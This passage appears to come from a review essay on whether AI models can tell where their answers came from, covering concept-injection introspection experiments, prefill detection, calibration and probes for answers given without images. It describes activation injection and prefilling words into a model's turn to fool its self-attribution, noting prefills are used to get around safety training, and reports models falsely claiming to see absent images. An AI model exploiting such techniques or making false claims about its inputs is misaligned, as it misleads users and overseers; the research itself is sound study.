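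Khan and Bhuyan's test doesn't fully support their conclusion that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The planted words contain part of the answer, so a model that moved its citation may have used them in the second run, even if they were a poor source. The result does show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage when a better source is available. It is little evidence of whether the unchanged citations were faithful, since a model can answer from memory and then cite the most suitable passage.

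### How people tell perception from imagination

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human memory. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye coined the term *reality monitoring* for the processes people use to distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. Johnson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that the question arose from the view that people construct their memories. If they do, something must keep those memories from becoming fabrications.

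*Qualities of the unreal* (Schooler et al., 1986) summarises the theory that memories of real events should contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, because they result from perception. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them (cognitive operations). *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains that, on this account, people infer a memory's source from such features, and sometimes from outside evidence such as a train ticket, because memories aren't labelled with their source.

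In one experiment, 45 people studied familiar word pairs. Some pairs were complete, such as "Laurel and Hardy", while in others participants had to supply the missing second word. Later they saw or heard only the first word and had to say whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or never encountered the pair before. They were more accurate when they had spoken the pairs aloud than when they had only thought them.

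People also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. One proposed reason is that they expect to remember the effort of producing a word, so when they remember no effort, they assume the word came from outside.

### Reality monitoring in language models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted the word-pair task for six models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. The model either received both words and had to copy the second, or received one word and a blank to fill. It then had to say whether the second word was "external" or "internal". Both the supplied words and the model's own words end up in the conversation, so the task tests whether the model can keep track of who contributed what, rather than whether it can tell if "Paris" came from a document or from memory.

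When asked immediately where the words came from, all six models identified their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4% right when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when the steps came in separate turns, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to 47.9% in separate turns.

Some of these errors began with miscopying. When the small Gemma model did everything in one reply, it changed the supplied word in 63.2% of trials. If it then called the word "internal", that was scored as an error, even though the word it had written was its own. In the 53 trials where it copied the word correctly, it always named the right source. With separate turns, it miscopied only 10.4% of the words, but it named the right source for just 53.5% of the 129 it copied correctly. So a model can report content correctly and still be close to guessing about the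 source.

In a second experiment the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before any source questions. Average accuracy across the six models changed as follows:

| Condition after the delay | Supplied words | Model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.34% | 38.46% | 57.4% |
| Feedback after each response | 56.50% | 56.68% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models called 61.54% of their own words "external". Much of their apparent advantage in recognising supplied words therefore came from a tendency to answer "external". Most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. People have a bias in the same direction, but the experiment doesn't show that the cause is the same.

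Feedback on whether each response was right removed the bias on average without raising overall accuracy, but these averages combine opposite effects. With the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B became better at distinguishing the sources, but its confidence became misleading about which answers were right. The small Gemma model began to reverse its answers and did worse than chance.

After a delay, people in such experiments no longer have the list in front of them, whereas a model can in principle attend to the earlier turns and check whether the user left a blank. The poor results suggest that these models often fail to look up information that is in their own context. Another possibility is that the software cut the earliest pairs when a long conversation exceeded the context limit, which Ranjan and colleagues left at the default setting.

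Afendulev and colleagues found the trace in dialogues of fewer than 300 tokens, where the question about the source came straight after the answer. Whether models can still use such a trace many turns later is an open question. A service that removes an old document and recomputes the cache from the remaining text might lose the trace.

### Comparing activations with and without a document

If a method could read the source of an answer directly from a model's activations, the model's own report would be unnecessary. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards such a method. The title refers to cases where nobody can tell from the text of an answer whether the model read it or recalled it, as with "Paris" when the document is true.

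Borrowing the idea of reality monitoring, they run a model with a passage in its context and again without it. At selected layers they record the activations at the last token, *h*_c with the passage and *h*₀ without it. They then measure how far the passage moved the activations along a chosen direction *v*:

shift(ℓ) = ⟨*h*_c(ℓ) − *h*₀(ℓ), *v*(ℓ)⟩

A simple classifier uses these shifts to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data. Yu and colleagues use this prediction as a stand-in for the source, because a model can recite a passage from memory only if it was trained on that text or something similar.

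The tests covered nine models, with 250 Wikipedia passages for each. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random passage from the training data above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods that used only how predictable the passage was to the model scored 0.55 to 0.60.

Yu and colleagues say the method can't show whether any single answer came from the context or from memory. A model may have seen a passage in training and still take its answer from the context. It may also answer from memory when a new passage closely resembles ones it saw in training. They add that finding no difference would not show that a model uses its documents reliably, and that some other property of the passages might have caused the differences they found.

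One such property is the age of the passages. Those labelled as training data date from before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. The models date from 2024, so their training data may well include many of the newer passages, in which case the classifier could be separating older text from newer. In one check, Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic and most of the signal remained, but this does not rule out an effect of age. On another Wikipedia benchmark, the method scored 0.48 to 0.55, about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where that benchmark's two groups of text came from. But such differences would normally make the groups easier to separate, and the method worked well on books that were also split by source.

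To close the gap, Yu and colleagues call for experiments that force a model to use one source or the other. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, build training examples in roughly this way. They prompt models either to recall a name that the text withholds or to read a name from the text, and report that a linear probe trained on the models' activations can reliably tell the two apart. The labels for recall are secure, since a withheld name can only come from the model's own knowledge. The labels for reading are less certain if the model already knew the name, because it could have given the same answer without the text.

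## What experiments on introspection show about access to inputs

A source report is hard to grade when the document and the model's memory agree. Lindsey avoids this problem by creating the internal state that the model has to report. In experiments first published in October 2025, he used a method he calls *concept injection*, in which he added the activation pattern for a concept to a model while it ran and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

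If a user asks a model in conversation what is on its mind and it mentions bread, the user can't check the answer as a researcher who has just injected "bread" could. The user doesn't know what a correct answer would be.

### How concept injection works

The method has four steps:

1. The researcher sends the model "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it starts to reply.
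2. The researcher does the same with many other words and subtracts their average from the activations for "bread". The difference is a vector that stands for bread.
3. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes this question and writes its reply, the researcher adds the vector to its activations at the same layer. Control runs use the same prompt without the vector.

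In symbols, the activations *h* become

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*a* − *ā*)

where *a* is the recording for "bread", *ā* is the average for the other words, and *α* is the strength of the injection.

The prompt is identical in both kinds of run, so an outsider could not tell them apart by reading it, but might learn something from the reply. In one run with the vector for "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. It could have inferred that thought from its own earlier words. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept.

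By this rule, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 words, at the best strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models tested. In 100 control trials, none of Anthropic's publicly released models reported a thought.

To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model did not say "yes" more often. He also checked whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

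Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections could make the model report perceiving things that weren't there. With "dust", it described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust". Even successful trials confirm only that the model noticed a thought and named it correctly. Its claims about how the thought felt may be invented.

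### Separating a thought from the supplied text

Concept vectors come from activations that a text produces, so an injection might make a model "read" a word that isn't there. Lindsey tested this by showing models a sentence and injecting an unrelated concept over its tokens. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. A judge model scored the named word by picking the closest match from ten words, so chance was 10%. The copy counted as correct only if it matched the sentence exactly.

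All the models answered both questions correctly at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. A model can therefore correctly report what a text says while also reporting a concept that is present only in its activations. But the Opus models did substantially worse when Lindsey removed the instruction "Answer immediately".

He suggests that earlier layers may hold the words themselves and later layers more abstract content, with different attention heads retrieving each. The question would then determine which heads the model uses. This would explain the result, but the task requires less of the model than reporting a source does. An instruction to repeat the line already specifies where to look, whereas to say whether 47.10 came from the receipt, the model has to start with the figure and work out its source.

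*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gave six vision-language models an image and asked each to state the main object it saw, whether a researcher had injected a thought, and what the thought was. The prompt said that an injected thought was separate from the image. To inject a thought, the researchers added a concept vector only at the start of the model's turn and while it wrote, so the concept never entered the image or the question.

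Only Gemma-3-27B did well. When shown a plain grey image, it correctly named the concept as a thought, without also reporting that it saw it, in 34.7% of trials. It reported an injection in just 3 of 972 trials without one. The injection alone did not usually make the model say the concept word. When the researchers repeated the injections but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind, the model gave the exact word 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they asked about thoughts.

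Its reports about the source were much less stable. The share of trials in which it claimed to *see* the injected concept in the grey image rose from 0% with weak injections to 22.7% at the standard strength and 51% at twice that strength. A real object in the image also made correct thought reports rare:

| Image | Reported an injection | Named the concept as a thought only |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, 150 concepts | 44.7% | 34.7% |
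| Generated picture of another object | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Grey, 36 everyday categories | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Photograph of another object | 12.0% | 1.9% |

When the researchers injected the thought at a slightly earlier layer, Gemma did better with an object in view. It identified both the object and the thought correctly in 9% of trials, for example by reporting that it saw a laptop and was thinking of an airplane.

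Gemma also made the opposite mistake. With one rewording of the prompt, it reported an injected thought on 93% of object images when the researchers had injected nothing, and it named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. When the researchers injected objects while models described real photographs, the objects appeared in up to 87% of the captions, but yes/no answers about the pictures changed much less.

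A strong enough internal representation can thus be mistaken for something in the image. The model's prior might have the same effect if it strongly favours a particular fare, but Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not test ordinary expectations. A simpler possible explanation for the strongest injections is that they push the model to write the concept word at the first opportunity, whatever that part of the reply is supposed to describe.

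### How a model decides that words were its own

Lindsey also tested whether models can recognise words that somebody else put in their turn. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or if it was an accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

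He then repeated the test, injecting the vector for "bread" over the sentence that came before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and in some replies it made up a reason why the sentence had reminded it of bread. Injecting an unrelated concept had a smaller effect. Injecting "bread" only over the later question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", had no similar effect.

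The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so a model that judged only by that text would have disowned "bread" both times. The tested model's judgement must therefore have drawn on activations from before the prefilled word, which remain in the KV cache. Lindsey suggests that attention heads compare the word in the answer with the word the model had been about to produce. If so, the model checks whether the word fits its earlier prediction rather than looking up a record of having written it, and a researcher can fool that check by planting a matching prediction.

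The injection's exact effect is less certain. The vector comes from moments when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may imitate an intention to say the word. It may also have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when the model considered the question afresh. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a spectrum. Either way, the result agrees with the cache transplants by Afendulev and colleagues, in which reports about an answer's source also followed cached activations rather than the visible text.

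A check of this kind would not be enough for a model to report where a figure came from. If a model tested whether 47.10 fitted what it had been about to say, the figure would fit equally well whether the model had read it on the receipt or guessed it. The check can detect words that someone else supplied, but in both of these cases the model produced the answer itself.

In less controlled settings, models also rely on more superficial clues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models simple preference questions, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbusters, then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's turn (a "prefill"). When asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own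 text.

Mismatched style influenced whether models flagged a prefill more than any other factor. In longer transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. Some models were also more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. An outsider could use all of these clues, so a model can correctly answer "Did you write this?" without introspection.

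### Noticing an anomaly without identifying it

The follow-up by Lederman and Mahowald suggests that models often detect an injection without access to its content. They tested 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, but they named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs.

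When Qwen and Llama misidentified an injected concept, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses did not tend to resemble the injected concept, as they should have if the models had partial access to the content.

Two further experiments with Qwen distinguish noticing an injected thought from naming its concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model still reported a thought about as often, but it named the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. Correct names also appeared later in its replies than wrong ones. They conclude that the model detects something unusual, and that the continuing injection then sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

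Even Qwen's detection of injected thoughts is partly an artefact of the question. At many layers, it said "yes" just as often when asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At one of the better layers, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials. At these better layers, Qwen still said "yes" more often about its own injected thoughts than to any of these control questions, so it has some sensitivity to the real injection. But a user who saw only the "yes" could not tell whether it came from that sensitivity.

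### Signals that do not reach the answer

Models may also register more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts through *features*, patterns in the activations that researchers can isolate and change. One group of features, called "gates", pushes the model to answer "No" by default. An injected concept activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. These suppress the gates, and the model can then report a thought. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their values from uninjected runs, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

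This behaviour comes from *post-training*, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of runs without an injection and about as often in runs with one. Macar and colleagues also tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. Training on example answers did not help it tell the two kinds of run apart, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) did. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Further training on only the better answers did not help, so the contrast within each pair seems to matter.

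Post-training also appears to hide part of the ability. Removing the direction in the activations that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. The researchers think models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses correct reports as well as false ones.

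In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first turn of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through what remained in the KV cache. A user who asks "Did you read that on the receipt?" after getting an answer puts the model in a similar position.

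With a plain question, the injection raised the model's probability of answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how information from earlier activations reaches later tokens and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The cause of this drop is unknown. It could be the default denial that Macar and colleagues found, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this.

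Learning that introspection was possible does not fully explain the model's performance. A vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", worked best when meaningless filler text replaced the informative document, reaching 84% accuracy (chance is 50%). In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Models' answers about their own states depend heavily on wording, in ways that researchers can't yet predict.

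The cache also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. With the most favourable prompt, readouts of activations near the end of the network identified "programming" from a list of nine concepts with 99.9% probability and "death" with 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". The activations carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. Although this seems to conflict with the view that models detect an injection without identifying its content, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's reply that such a readout shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them.

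### Training models to detect injections

Training can make models' reports of concepts injected into their activations far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to say whether a concept had been injected and which one. In the paper's first version, DeepSeek-7B's success rate on new concepts rose from 0.4% to 85% at the best injection strength. A later version tested seven models on 121 new concepts. In that version, DeepSeek-7B detected only 50.0% of injections, but Qwen 2.5 7B went from 0.6% to 85.5% and Qwen 2.5 32B from 7.9% to 95.5%. None of the trained models gave false alarms when nothing was injected.

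A trained version of Gemma 2 9B learned to recognise only a certain family of disturbances. It detected 89% of vectors made by the same method as those in its training, but at most 9% of vectors that came from other methods and pointed in clearly different directions. It ignored random vectors. Training also damaged other abilities. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although scaling back the weight changes recovered part of the loss.

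Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured a wrong answer to factual questions, and the trained models gave that answer more often than the untrained ones. The computation that produces the report seems to have little influence on the computation that produces the answer. This separation would be tolerable when a model reports its sources, because if it gave a fare from memory and said so, the user would at least know to check the receipt.

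### From an injected concept to an ordinary photo

These experiments show that a model's reports can sometimes depend on its internal states, but a model that notices an injected concept may still be unable to tell whether it read the receipt.

Singh and colleagues object that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. The original test includes only normal runs and injected runs, so a model could pass by detecting that its state is unusual, without recognizing that someone altered its activations. The researchers added a third kind of run, with no injection but with a line such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often labelled these runs as injections too. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly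 reported no intervention.

Defenders of the experiments have partial replies. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that a model can report an intervention, and leave open whether their signal would distinguish altered activations from altered text. Singh and colleagues themselves expect that training could teach models the difference. They also point out that a system could monitor its own states without registering their origin. This is a fair point about introspection in general, but a source report is a claim about that origin.

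The objection is stronger for ordinary guesses. A model that gives the old fare of 45.00 from memory is doing the same thing as when it answers any factual question. Nothing has disturbed its activations, so a mechanism that detects disturbances would not flag the guess. It might even wrongly flag a receipt with a surprising total that the model has read correctly.

The default answers also differ. Post-trained models normally answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts, which is why false alarms are so rare, but they tend to write "I can see" when asked about a receipt. To avoid a false access or source report, a model would need an internal signal that the photo was missing or unused, and the signal would have to override that usual phrase. Macar and colleagues found gates that suppress a claim until there is evidence for it, but their experiments give no reason to think that similar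 features suppress "I can see".

Lindsey is also cautious about generalising. Prefill detection in Opus 4.1 was most sensitive to injections slightly past the middle of the network, while the other two tasks worked best with injections about two thirds of the way through. He thinks the simplest explanation is that models have several narrow mechanisms and no general ability to inspect themselves. He adds that the results may not carry over to natural conditions, because training doesn't include injected concepts.

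Prefill detection is the best evidence on the other side. Models disown a prefilled word without any injection, and the injection only shows what that judgement depends on. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may have developed because it helps models spot words that users insert into their responses to get around safety training. A similar mechanism for images could exist if training had made it useful.

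A more direct test would leave the photo and text unchanged but prevent the answer's tokens from using the image, then ask the model whether it read the total in the photo. The closest existing results come from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. In their experiments, the best model could sometimes tell an injected thought from a blank grey image, but seldom from a photograph of a real object.

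## Confidence and internal signals of guessing

A model that cannot report where an answer came from may still be able to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. If it gives 47.10 for the bus pass and adds that it is 60% sure, the user has a reason to check. But the user will probably assume the model is unsure because a digit was smudged, even if the model never received the photo.

### Calibration and the missing X-rays

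*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort *n* answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

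Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0.

Suppose a hospital's software fails to attach the X-rays to 100 questions. A model begins every answer with "the image shows", states 60% confidence each time, and gets 60 answers right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is (100/100) · |0.60 − 0.60| = 0, which means perfect calibration, even though all 100 claims about the image are false. Asadi and colleagues found that real models also answer many medical questions correctly without the images.

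The 60% is the model's confidence in its answer. Researchers have to separately measure its confidence that it received an X-ray. If the model said it was 95% sure that each X-ray had arrived, its ECE on that question would be |0 − 0.95| = 0.95.

Even a model's confidence that it received an upload can be calibrated but useless for detecting failures. If 5% of uploads fail and the model always says it is 95% sure that it has the image, its ECE is 0, but it never flags a failed upload. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, which for answers is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, which is chance level.

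### Stated confidence as the image gets worse

Early research on this subject dealt with text. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. The models did well at both tasks, although their predictions of whether they knew the answer were poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks. The predicted probability of knowing also rose when the context contained relevant source material. That is sensible, but it means the prediction didn't distinguish between remembering an answer and having it in a document.

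Later studies asked vision-language models to state their confidence as a number. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on 100 food photos with four possible answers each, and degraded the photos with blur, glare, darkness and other common faults. One model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a confidence. The other, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest photos, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. Its expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.65, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

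The probabilities that Qwen2-VL gave to the tokens of its answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. Under the strongest glare, where it made 13 errors, token probability had an AUROC of 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69. On undamaged photos the scores were 0.92 and 0.49, but both depend on a single error, because the model got 99 of those 100 photos right. On the darkest photos token probability scored only 0.62, not clearly better than chance.

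Larger models have similar problems. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) found that the stated confidence of three models did not fall along with their accuracy as images got worse. The models often recognised heavy blur and declined to answer, but were less likely to recognise random noise, which they sometimes mistook for a pointillist painting. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged whether images were real or synthetic. It was right 65% of the time when it stated a confidence of 5, and 29% of the time when it stated 7.

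Confidence measures based on token probabilities can also be unreliable. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added noise to the parts of an image that contained the answer and found that token-based confidence stayed stable while accuracy dropped sharply. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, measured confidence from the probabilities of multiple-choice options. With damaged images and misleading documents, the expected calibration error (ECE) of four open models ranged from 0.16 to 0.30.

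Replacing the image with text also harms calibration. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that models became severely overconfident when given a detailed caption instead of the image. Calibration partly recovered when they were given a new picture generated from the same caption, even though it added no reliable information about the original. Calibration therefore seems to depend more on having a picture than on how much information the models have, though they may just be better at using pictures than long descriptions.

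Training can bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that this training lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's average expected calibration error from 0.432 to 0.116 on ten benchmarks. They then replaced the model's written description of the image with a different one and remeasured its confidence. Confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases before the training and in 82% to 90% after it.

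Yang and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence does not reflect what it wrote about the image. A model could reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions. But the original image was still in the context when the model stated its confidence, so it may have been right to disregard a substitute description. Swapping the image and keeping the description would show which explanation is correct. Either way, "visual confidence" in this method means the model's confidence that it saw the image correctly, assuming it received the right one.

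### Asking about the image instead of the answer

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the two kinds of confidence should be measured separately. The study paired each question with four images: the right one, another from the same field, one from a different field, and a black rectangle. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty for about 76% of the wrong or black images, and GPT-5.4 did so for about 97%.

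The researchers then told the models to label each image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answering. Claude Opus 4.8 now labelled about 15% of the wrong or black images as related, and GPT-5.4 about 24%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because they come from the models' own labels, while the earlier ones come from a judge model that looked for uncertainty in the ordinary answers. But the difference is far too large to be explained by the change in method. Weaker models did not benefit in the same way. BLIP2 labelled every image as related, and Phi-3.5-Vision labelled nearly every image as unrelated.

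Uncertainty about the answer was a poor indicator of whether the model had been given the right image. Miah and colleagues sampled several answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured how much their meanings varied, a common sign of uncertainty. On wrong images from the same field, this measure detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the model's own classification. A model that bases its answers on the same typical X-ray every time will answer consistently even when the image is wrong.

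### Mirage Probes

These tests use images that cannot support an answer. It is harder to tell whether a model is ignoring an image that can. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in models' activations. They first had to label responses, which they did as follows:

1. Ask the model a question with the image, and again without it.
2. If both responses give the same answer in similar words, label the response with the image "mirage-like".
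3. If the response without the image expresses uncertainty or states that the question needs an image, label the response with the image "non-mirage-like".
4. Discard the remaining cases, in which the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer, or very different wording, with it.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. If different versions of a question led to different labels, they kept one response with each label as a pair. Both responses in a pair concern the same image and nearly the same question, so a probe cannot tell them apart by topic.

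The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and three benchmarks. With the image present, probes could predict the label from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results), the output of the attention operations, individual attention heads, and the MLP blocks that process each position after attention. They detected no signal in the vision encoder or the projector. This was inevitable for the pairs, because those components process only the image, which is the same for both responses.

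Most of the probes used activations averaged over the words of the response. If mirage-like responses contained fewer hedges, for example, a probe could succeed by detecting hedges. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore trained a simple text classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the responses. A probe has to beat this baseline to show that the activations contain information beyond the visible text. The table shows accuracy for training on pairs, where chance is 50%. The linear probe and the difference probe read the residual stream.

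| Model | Benchmark | Text only | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The linear probe beat the text baseline in every row, in two cases by only one to three percentage points. The paper states that this held everywhere in the network, but for Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe on the MLP blocks scored 63.3%, below the baseline's 66.7%. The pairs in that case contained only 18 responses. When the researchers trained on all labelled responses instead of pairs, the baseline beat the residual-stream linear probe on every benchmark, with 81.5% against 65.1% for Qwen on MMMU-Pro. Without the pairs, then, the label can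 often be predicted from the wording alone.

The difference probe's scores may make it look more useful than it is. Its input is the model's activations with the image minus its activations without it. But the response without the image also determines the label, and a model that is writing "I cannot see an image" will have different activations from one that is describing an X-ray. The probe can therefore succeed partly by detecting that response, which anyone who has already run the model without the image could read directly.

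### Why the label is a proxy

The label is based on what the model does without an image, so it doesn't show whether the model used the image when it had one. A correct reading of a normal chest X-ray counts as mirage-like if the model would also have guessed "normal" without the image, even if it used the image. The label can also miss a model that admits it needs an image when there is none but answers from its prior when it gets one.

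The pairs add another difficulty. The image stays the same within a pair, and the two cases differ in whether a particular wording led the model to admit that the image was missing, so the probe may detect how strongly a wording encourages guessing. Altering the relevant detail in the image would give a more direct label. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their label is a behavioural proxy and that their evidence is correlational.

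### Two possible kinds of mirage

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In a *spurious image* mirage, the model internally represents visual content that isn't there and answers from it. For example, it might represent a typical chest X-ray and describe its lungs. In a *textual bias* mirage, the model answers from the question alone, without representing any image. For example, it might choose "pneumonia" because the question mentions fever and a cough. Removing guessable questions from benchmarks and training data would address only textual bias mirages.

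Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirage-like responses as needing an image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. If spurious images cause most mirages on VQA-RAD, while the other benchmarks mix the two kinds, a single probe should work better on VQA-RAD.

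They also introduce a *Prior Harnessing Index*, which measures how much the text of a question *Q* helps a model find the correct answer *a*\*:

PHI(*Q*) = log p(*a*\* | *Q*) − log p(*a*\* | *Q*∅)

Here *Q*∅ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question text made the correct answer less likely. These results fit the proposal, but they also fit a simpler explanation based on question format. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice benchmarks, and a prompt that lists the options makes the correct one more likely than an empty prompt does, even if the model doesn't know the answer. VQA-RAD instead has open and yes/no questions.

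Another test went against the proposal. If mixing the two kinds of mirage makes a probe less accurate, separating them should help. When the researchers trained probes only on the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that GPT-5-mini classified as needing an image, accuracy on such questions was 58%. They respond that the probed model may not need an image to answer a question that seems to require one. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis. Confirming it would require changing the supposed image representation and checking whether the answer changes.

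Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) give one account of both kinds in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They assume, but do not observe, that a model without an image averages over the images it would expect. Its answer would then be close to the one it would give about the most likely image. They also say that ordinary training never penalises either kind, because it includes no questions with missing or mismatched images.

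### Familiar names and false familiarity

Researchers better understand a related signal that indicates whether a model knows anything about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found features that were active almost exclusively on one group or the other. The "unknown" feature responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

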